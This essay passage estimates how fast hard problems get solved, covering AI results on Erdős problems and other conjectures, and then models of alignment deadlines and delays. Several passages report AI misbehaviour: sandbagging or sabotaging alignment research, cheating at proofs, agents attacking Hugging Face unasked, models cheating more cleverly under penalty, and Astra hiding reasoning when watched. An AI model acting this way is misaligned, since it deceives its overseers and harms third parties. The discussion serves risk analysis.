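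For the later period, Sawhney and Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), counted 685 open problems out of 1,105 on 31 October 2025. By August 2026 the list had 652 open problems and 565 solved ones. The number of solved problems had risen by 145, but Bloom had also added 112 problems, some of which probably already had solutions. The number of problems that went from open to solved is therefore between 33 and 145, depending on how many of the added problems were already solved. The central estimate in the table assumes that 38% were, the same share as on the existing list.

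| | January 2024 to August 2025 | November 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from open to solved | 111 | about 102 (33 to 145) |
| Problems open at a time | at most about 620 | about 670 |
| Changes per open problem per year | 11% or more | about 19% (6% to 27%) |

On the central estimate, the rate rose by at most three-quarters, and it may not have risen at all. The earlier rate is more surprising because it is over ten times the rate for famous conjectures and comes mostly from before AI systems could solve research problems. The earlier rate is high partly because the list includes many minor questions, and partly because "open" on the site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution, so some of the 111 changes recorded proofs that were already years old.

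### Old papers, easy problems and new ability

AI systems are good at finding such proofs. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found existing research he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). That Christmas, two AI enthusiasts posted a solution to Problem 333 that they believed was the first fully autonomous one by a language model. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Problem 397 was a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026).

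In January 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported that an AI system run on 700 conjectures the site listed as open had found four new solutions and nine forgotten ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the figure combines new and forgotten solutions and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The split still gives a rough idea of how many of the 102 changes were new solutions. If the proportion was the same, four in 13, about 31 were new, or 6% a year. The true share could be higher, because later changes are more likely to be new once someone has found the forgotten papers.

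Many of the newly solved problems were also ones that hardly anyone had tried. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of these problems were obscure until the website revived them, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. A backlog of easy problems produces a burst of solutions, and the rate falls once those problems are solved.

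In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about the unit distance problem, which had been neither neglected nor already solved in an old paper. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. Most mathematicians believed him, and many had published partial results. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows, using tools from algebraic number theory that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

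Adamczewski and Bloom provide a more controlled test. Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. Five AI models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) resolved none.

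Further runs make it unlikely that Astra's two successes against zero were luck. Astra resolved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. All the models had access to the same problems and the same older papers, so the difference must come from the models themselves. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved five of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One was a question from 1931 about sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem", and Astra disproved his conjecture.

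These results allow a fairer comparison with famous conjectures than the whole list does. Adamczewski and Bloom name three famous Erdős problems, including unit distance, that AI systems had solved before Bloom made his selection. Adding them back gives 71 problems, of which AI systems had resolved eight by September 2026. Resolving that many at 1% a year would take about 12 years. The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out any prominent problems that people solved without AI in the same months, and because all of these problems come from fields that suit language models.

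### Why announced successes can't give a rate

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from Astra that the company said had cost less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI did not say how many times it had spent $2,000 without getting a result. Ten successes could mean that Astra solved half the problems, if OpenAI tried 20, or one in 400, if it tried 4,000.

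Adamczewski and Bloom, following the mathematician Terence Tao, list other gaps in such announcements. Companies often leave out how much computing they used and how much mathematicians guided the system. It can also be unclear how much of a solution already existed. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, which collects AI-assisted claims about open problems, presents its sample as evidence of what kinds of claims people make rather than as a count of problems solved.

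A few groups have reported how many problems they tried.

| Problems | Tried | Resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished results that mathematicians had already proved (First Proof, second round) | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| OpenAI's internal evaluation, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 groups of claimed results | about 9% |
| Erdős conjectures chosen for difficulty, one attempt by Astra | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
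| Erdős statements already in formal language (Google DeepMind, May 2026) | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Erdős conjectures listed as open (Google DeepMind, January 2026) | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |

The shares differ mainly because the problems differ. The counts also need careful reading, because the nine statements in the fourth row belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those unambiguously resolved. The shares are per search, not per year, so the 0.6% in the last row matches the lower of the historical yearly rates only by coincidence. To turn a share into a yearly rate, we would need to know how often someone will search again with a better system.

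Epoch AI created another set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, to supply what *About FrontierMath* calls a "denominator" for AI results. The solution to each of its 50 problems is an object that a program can check, such as a graph or algorithm. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so a system that solved everything solvable might score only 60%. According to Epoch, even the most impressive AI results up to July 2026 applied known techniques and did not develop new theory.

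### How much have people checked?

OpenAI's largest release came on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, and the company says it gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The number of groups is about 9% of the number of problems tried. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. If that share holds for the groups, about 156 had a machine-checked result, which lowers the figure to 4%.

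The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two built on that manuscript. It revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would show what kind of problem is hard for it.

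Some mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself, because they are so specific. Such answers may be good mathematics, but when a model generates and answers a question in the same week, the result is not evidence of how quickly AI can resolve old conjectures.

The table gives the state of the main claims at the end of November 2026.

| Claim | Announced | State of checking |
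|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | May | Nine mathematicians verified and explained it |
| Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | July | Verified by computer within a day; the two-dimensional case is still open |
| A complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere | August | Lean version exists; experts find it plausible and are still examining it |
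| Navier–Stokes breakdown with an outside force | September | Lean proof exists; people dispute what it settles |
| 722 manuscripts | October | Less than half have Lean proofs |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown without an outside force | November | No independent check yet |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a Millennium Prize is offered for showing whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the question for 88 hours and announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that a smooth flow can break down. Liu counts this as a different problem because the proof adds an outside force to the fluid, though the official description of the prize allows some outside forces. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing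 (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it.

The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, has had the most thorough machine check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with Claude, released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

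1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output.
3. Two separate programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several independently written proof checkers accepted every step.

Nobody has read the whole proof. According to Mint, Alpöge wrote that he was presenting it before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years before it considers a prize. An award is therefore unlikely before the end of 2028.

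The solution of one Millennium problem in 2026 is only moderately strong evidence that the old rates no longer hold. If each of the six open problems has a 1% chance of being solved in a given year, there is a 6% chance that at least one will be. If Navier–Stokes also counts, the evidence is much stronger, since the chance of two being solved in one year is about one in 700.

### What should replace the old rates?

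A constant yearly chance of being solved no longer describes these problems well. When a better model appears, someone runs it on a whole list, and it solves some share of the problems within days. Running the same model again helps less. Astra never resolved 63 of the hard Erdős conjectures, though it completed 172 attempts on 56 of them. The yearly rate therefore depends on how often better models arrive and how much of the remaining list each one can solve.

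If one better model arrives each year and each resolves 3% of the remaining hard problems, the half-life is 23 years. If each resolves 11%, as AI systems did with the 71 well-known Erdős problems, the half-life is about six years. Both are far below the half-lives of 69 and 117 years from the studies of conjectures. But one year of data can't show whether the share will stay the same. It could grow as models improve, or shrink once only problems that need new techniques remain.

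These figures also apply best to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, the subjects of most Erdős problems and the fields where language models have done best. The old rates still fairly describe what mathematicians achieved without these models, and may remain the better guide for problems on which the models make no progress.

### Why alignment might share the gain

Some results in alignment research are theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann, for example, proved that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. An AI system that can settle a 95-year-old question about sets of numbers could presumably also help with problems of this kind, once someone has stated them in Lean.

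Machine-checked proofs would also help with alignment because nobody has to trust a proof's author. In the tests by Adamczewski and Bloom, the model worked in one sealed environment and a program called Comparator checked its proof in another. They designed the setup to withstand a model that was trying to cheat. Comparator rejects a submission that proves a slightly different statement, changes a definition, or assumes the result. If researchers could turn more of alignment into problems with machine-checkable proofs, even a badly misaligned system could do useful work on it.

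Most alignment research will never take the form of theorems, but much of it consists of experiments. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, distinguishes empirical alignment research, in which people run experiments on models, from conceptual research, which depends more on argument. He is more hopeful about automating empirical research, because people can judge experiments on AI much as they judge experiments in other sciences. AI systems could then run many experiments on how to supervise other systems, and the results might help people judge conceptual work too.

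Anthropic makes a similar claim in the title of an August 2026 paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Automated researchers are well suited to failures that someone has already found and can measure, because they can try thousands of changes to training and keep the ones that reduce the failure. They can work the same way on another measurable target described earlier, the share of a performance gap that a strong model recovers under a weak supervisor.

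### What a machine can't check

People first had to check that the Riemann hypothesis proof stated the hypothesis correctly, which no program could do. This was easy because the hypothesis has had a fixed meaning since 1859 and experts had already written it in Lean. People still dispute whether OpenAI's formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem captures the problem they care about, even though fluid equations are far more precise than anything in alignment. A correct proof that a system is "safe" would be of little use if the definition of safety left out something important.

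Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures how well AI systems solve problems, not how well they find them. This could matter a great deal for alignment. In the two-stage model from the previous section, where finding the right question takes 50 years on average, answering it ten times as fast gives a 7% chance of a solution within ten years. Even instant answers would raise that only to 18%. If the question were already known, the same tenfold speed-up would make the chance 63%.

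Checking by people also limits speed. If it takes up a share c of the original research time, and AI does everything else s times as fast, the research as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (c + (1 − c)/s).

When a machine does all the checking, speeding up the rest of the work a hundredfold makes the research almost a hundred times faster. If checking by people originally took 20% of the time, the same speed-up makes the research less than five times as fast, and no further improvement in the AI could raise that above five times. Mathematicians already face this limit. First Proof used thirty referees for 39 short submissions, and at that ratio OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need more than 500 referees. Some experiments also have steps that must happen one after another, and neither faster reasoning nor faster checking shortens them.

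The greatest difficulty Carlsmith sees in conceptual research is that people may be unable to tell good work from bad. Researchers already disagree about conceptual questions, as their opposite verdicts on Claude 3 Opus show, so they cannot reliably grade an AI system's answers or train it to give better ones. A system trained to produce arguments that experts approve of might learn to be persuasive instead of correct.

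The researcher would also be an AI system whose own alignment is in question. Carlsmith considers whether such a system might hold back its best work or sabotage the research, for example by recommending a training method that leaves its own goals in place. A dishonest AI researcher might gain a great deal from a false alignment result that people believe, whereas a dishonest mathematician gains nothing by sending a false proof to Lean, which would reject it.

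Automated research can go wrong even without sabotage. Suppose 5% of an automated researcher's results contain a serious mistake and reviewers catch four out of five. About 1% of the results would then contain an unnoticed mistake, and a safety case that relies on 100 results would have a 63% chance of including at least one of these mistakes. To bring that chance below 10%, reviewers would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes. Lean can exceed that rate when checking proofs, but nobody has shown that people can reach it when reviewing alignment research. OpenAI's sign error shows how a single mistake can spread to work that builds on it.

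## What does a deadline change?

When there is a deadline, the important quantity is the chance that researchers solve alignment before people need the solution, and a median date alone isn't enough to calculate it. A mathematical conjecture has no such deadline. Hardly anyone outside mathematics would have noticed if Wiles had proved Fermat's Last Theorem twenty years later. But a solution to alignment may be useless if it comes even two years after someone builds a system that people can't control.

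The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this "philosophy with a deadline" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 29*, explains that a discovery makes some piece of knowledge available sooner. In most of mathematics and philosophy this matters little, and later people or machines will probably be better equipped to find the answer. Bostrom quoted a colleague's remark that a Fields medal shows its winner was capable of important work but didn't do it. In AI safety, having an answer sooner may matter a great deal, so Bostrom recommended working on problems that can't wait.

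Two forecasters with the same median date can give very different chances of a solution in the next few years, as the earlier comparison of a bell curve with a Pareto distribution showed. When the deadline is short, more uncertainty about how long a problem will take raises the chance of solving it in time.

### A race between two rates

The deadline is uncertain too. Suppose that researchers have a constant chance L per year of solving alignment, and that the deadline has a constant chance M per year of arriving. When one of the two finally happens, the chance that it is the solution equals its share of the combined rate:

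P(solution first) = L / (L + M).

A median deadline of T years makes M equal to 0.69/T, so a median of five years gives an M of about 0.139. The table shows the chance that the solution comes before the deadline for three values of L. The first two are the rates from the conjecture studies. The third is from the earlier effort reading, with α = 0.5 and total effort growing continuously at 25% a year.

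| Median deadline | L = 0.59% a year | L = 1% a year | L = 12.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2% | 3% | 27% |
| 5 years | 4% | 7% | 47% |
| 10 years | 8% | 13% | 64% |
| 25 years | 18% | 27% | 82% |

At the field's long-run growth of 21% a year, the effort reading gives a solution rate of about 9.5% a year and a 41% chance of a solution before a deadline with a five-year median. A forecaster who puts 85% weight on the calendar reading (1% a year) and 15% on the effort reading would get about a 12% chance of a solution before the same deadline.

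Five years is only an illustration, though it falls within the range of recent forecasts. In the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's current baseline scenario, AI systems start improving themselves explosively in 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #194*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50% and says the heads of AI companies are too optimistic. These forecasts concern different events, and nobody knows which event would be the real deadline for alignment.

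Missing the deadline may not lead to disaster either. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano compares the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if people build AI as fast as they can. If researchers have a 1% chance of solving the problem each year and the median deadline is five years away, they have a 93% chance of missing it. Someone who accepts those numbers but puts the chance of disaster at only 50% must believe that partial solutions or other precautions would often be enough.

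### What would a two-year delay be worth?

With two more years before the deadline, researchers fail only if they also find no solution in those two years. This multiplies the chance of failure by e^(−2L).

| L | Failure without a delay | Failure with a two-year delay | Relative reduction | Delay that would halve the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59% | 96% | 95% | 1% | 117 years |
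| 1% | 93% | 91% | 2% | 69 years |
| 12.5% | 53% | 41% | 22% | 5.5 years |

These figures assume that a five-year median deadline moves back while alignment research continues at the same rate. They help explain why people who worry about AI ask for such different delays. A two-year delay helps a lot if current research is making good progress. If alignment needs an idea that nobody has had, two years barely help, and only a delay of several decades would make a large difference. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the most pessimistic, propose a treaty of unlimited duration.

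In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow its improvement of AI capabilities. The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) quotes his two main reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. In terms of the race, Amodei believed M had risen. He proposed independent evaluators inside companies, an agreement among leading companies to limit the pace, and eventually an international agreement.

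Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. President Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and pointed to competition with China, and *National Review* suspected that the leading companies wanted the government to protect their position. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that a company that wants to slow down might not do so alone, because each week it waits, rivals can release a better model and attract its customers, investors and researchers.

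A delay also has costs, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to weigh against the benefits. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks that superintelligent AI could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that they would have about 1,400 if an AI that worked as intended kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, building it immediately increases life expectancy compared with never building it when

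(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. Even the 4% chance of success in the first table would be worth taking by this standard, since 4% of 1,400 years is 56.

Waiting can still be better than building immediately if the risk falls in the meantime. In most of Bostrom's examples, the best delay is less than ten years. He finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an earlier launch, because fast progress soon removes most of the risk and slow progress removes too little to justify waiting. The race model gives a similar result. With a five-year median deadline, a two-year delay raises the chance of success the most, by about 14 percentage points, when L is around one-third per year, and by less when L is much higher or lower.

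Bostrom also argues that the timing of a delay matters. He expects safety research to speed up when researchers have the actual system to study, and to slow down again once they have found the easier improvements. He therefore often favours moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. If L were 1% now and 12.5% at that stage, a two-year delay would reduce the chance of failure by 2% now and 22% then. Christiano, by contrast, thinks developers should probably slow down now, because they don't yet have the security and governance they would need to stop at the critical moment.

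A badly designed pause could make things worse. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. Work might move to less careful developers, for example, or people might pause too early, decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again. Hardware might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances much faster afterwards. If M is twice its old value when a two-year pause ends, and L is 12.5%, the chance of failure is 54%, compared with 53% without a pause.

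Bostrom's conclusions depend heavily on whose interests count. He considers only people alive today, and notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be justified if future generations also count. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, responds in *full speed ahead* that he finds the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Can more researchers make up for less time?

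In 2022 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, described a simple model in which adding researchers mostly can't make up for a lack of time. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of them into pieces that each take one person five years. That part could take 180 people five years or, more realistically, 1,800 people ten years, since most of them would be working on the wrong things. The other 100 person-years consist of four blocks of 25 years. Researchers can work on all four blocks at once, but each step within a block depends on the one before, so adding people doesn't make a block go faster.

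The whole job therefore takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, Soares argues, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all of the other 900 person-years of work. He was answering people who justified their work on AI capabilities by saying that it helped alignment even more.

The race looks much worse in this model. With a median deadline of five years, the chance that the deadline is still ahead after 25 years is

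2^(−25/5) = 3%,

and hiring can't improve it. A two-year delay raises it to 4%. If researchers have already done half of each block, the chance is 18%.

Soares thinks some work is slow because it needs new concepts, as when Einstein spent years developing general relativity. A field may also have to train a generation of researchers on a flawed framework before some of them understand the problem well enough to replace the framework. Soares considers even 25 years fast for this. He accepts that other work, such as observing how current systems behave, is easy to divide among researchers.

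One reader objected that all his examples come from mathematics and theory, where the work may be unusually hard to divide among many people, while wartime engineering shows how much large teams can speed up progress. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle, and that thousands of engineers could help once someone does.

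*Economic growth and parallelization of work* summarises a related argument that Yudkowsky had made about the economy. He thought safety research depended more than general AI research on insights that build on one another, which would make it harder to do in parallel. If so, faster economic growth would speed up AI more than safety, and slower growth would be better for the world. Christiano disagreed that safety work is especially hard to do in parallel.

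In the race model, if everything speeds up by the same factor, L and M rise together and the chance that the solution comes first stays the same. But starting from a five-year median deadline and L at 12.5%, doubling M while multiplying L by only 1.5 lowers that chance from 47% to 40%. The chance of success therefore depends less on how hard safety research is to divide up than on whether it is harder to divide up than AI research.

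AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory whose owner hires every available engineer. The factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, because the engineers have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. In AI research, more computers let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. A million automated researchers would also need a million useful and different things to do. If these limits are tight, automating research would speed up AI progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. That would give alignment researchers more time, though their own automated helpers would face similar limits.

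Crash programmes are the best evidence that money can speed up work on hard problems. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Its leaders didn't know which method of producing material for a bomb would work, so they built plants to enrich uranium in three ways and reactors to make plutonium. In 1944, when they found that their simplest bomb design wouldn't work with plutonium, they reorganised their main laboratory around another design and tested it within about a year. COVID-19 vaccine developers also saved time by carrying out steps in parallel that companies usually carry out in sequence. Governments paid them to manufacture doses before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked.

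In both cases, scientists already understood the basic principle and could quickly tell which approaches had succeeded. Extra money has done less where scientists lacked that understanding. The United States greatly expanded cancer research in 1971, but the cure that some campaigners hoped for by 1976 did not arrive. Alignment research probably includes both kinds of work, from fixing failures that developers can already measure to finding questions that nobody has yet stated.

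### Is there only one chance?

Soares and Yudkowsky also argue that time would not be enough, however long the delay. They make the case in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). They think that people with a hundred years and unlimited retries would probably solve alignment without much trouble. But people with three hundred years to develop a theory, and no chance to try it out, would very likely settle on a wrong one. The argument has three premises:

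1. Scientists usually reach a correct theory only after evidence has forced them to give up a wrong one.
2. The evidence that would expose a wrong theory of alignment arrives only when an AI becomes far smarter than people.
3. If the theory is wrong at that point, the AI kills everyone, so nobody can correct it.

To see how much retries could matter, suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of working. People who can try every two years for a century then have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. To do as well without retries, three centuries of theory would have to raise the chance for a single attempt from 5% to 92%. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the race model is too hopeful, because it assumes that researchers with enough time will find a solution and know that it works.

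They support the first premise with an example from astronomy. Scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun went around the Earth, and most rejected Copernicus's alternative until Galileo saw moons going around Jupiter. The example supports the first premise better than the second, because astronomers needed only a better instrument to see those moons. Interpretability tools might similarly reveal a flaw in a theory of alignment before anyone has to bet everything on it.

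Nuclear weapons researchers have relied on theory without a trial, once successfully and once not. Before the 1945 test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it couldn't. If they had been wrong, nobody could have tried again. But in 1954, American designers expected a hydrogen bomb to release about 6 megatons and it released 15, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. They made this mistake despite having well-tested equations, which alignment researchers don't have.

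Critics mostly attack the second premise. As described earlier, Garriga-Alonso replied to Hubinger that developers can fail many times with weaker systems and learn from each failure. Christiano adds that the first attempt doesn't have to be perfect. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he says he used to think an AI would need to understand exactly what people want over the very long term. He came to believe that it mostly needs to respect their short-term wishes well enough to let them stay in control and correct mistakes later. Such a system would allow retries even after it became very capable.

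The disagreement therefore depends on how many of the fatal flaws would also appear in weaker systems, where they would be survivable. Suppose a first design for a superintelligent system would contain an average of three fatal flaws, distributed at random. The chance that it contains none is e^(−3), or 5%. If developers find and fix 90% of such flaws in weaker systems, the average falls to 0.3 and the chance of having none rises to 74%. If they find and fix only half, the chance is 22%. Nobody knows what share of the flaws would appear in weaker systems, and another century of theoretical work might not reveal it.

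The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence that serious flaws show up early. Christiano says it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. But the agents lacked the ambition to take over completely and did not see people as obstacles. Developers got a warning and survived it, as critics of the second premise would expect.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that such trials are becoming less informative. Christiano reports that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Rodriguez writes that, about half the time, GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone would read that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

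A trial also helps only if people act on the result. Bostrom makes this point about the safety tests in his model, where a system with a risk r of causing a catastrophe fails each test with probability r. Such tests expose terrible systems well but do poorly at separating moderately dangerous ones. If nobody changes the systems between tests, one with a 20% risk passes three in a row 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. A developer whose system passed all three would therefore learn little about which of the two it had built.

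### Which deadline should researchers prepare for?

Because the deadline is uncertain, researchers must choose between preparing for an early one and preparing for a late one. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that early deadlines deserve more attention than their probability alone suggests. Only the people working now can help if AI arrives early, whereas many others will have time to work on its safety if it arrives late. With logarithmic returns, the value of one more person-year is inversely proportional to the total work a problem will receive, so the same effort achieves more on a problem that will receive less work.

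He compared deadlines within 20 years with deadlines 20 to 70 years away, using estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimates were that an early deadline was 0.22 times as likely as a late one, that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Extra work on the early problem was therefore worth

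0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

times as much as extra work on the late one.

That calculation ignores the people whom current work attracts to the field. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that adding 1% to the work done so far would keep the total 1% higher permanently. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has already received, and his colleagues' median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much. The result was 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the late problem was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. He expected the truth to lie between the two models and leaned weakly towards more work on early deadlines. The individual estimates varied widely, and those for the total amount of future work, for example, ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much.

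An early deadline looks more likely now. Cotton-Barratt's first period ends in 2035, and 80,000 Hours thinks AGI is more likely than not by then. If an early deadline is now as likely as a late one, the factor of 0.22 becomes 1 and the two results become 15 and 3, so early work has the advantage in both models. The other numbers are still guesses from 2015, when the field was much smaller.

Researchers could still make a mistake by preparing only for the early years, because half of all outcomes fall after the median by definition. Mowshowitz sees a real chance of losing control of AI in 2027, but he warns readers to prepare as well for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal. Cotton-Barratt also suggests separate efforts for early and late deadlines.

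Soares's model helps decide how to divide the work. Experiments on current systems suit an early deadline, because many people can do them at once. A 25-year line of theoretical research is useful only if the deadline is late, but it is still worth starting early because lost years can't be made up later. With a median deadline of five years, waiting five years to start would cut its chance of finishing in time from 3% to 1.6%.
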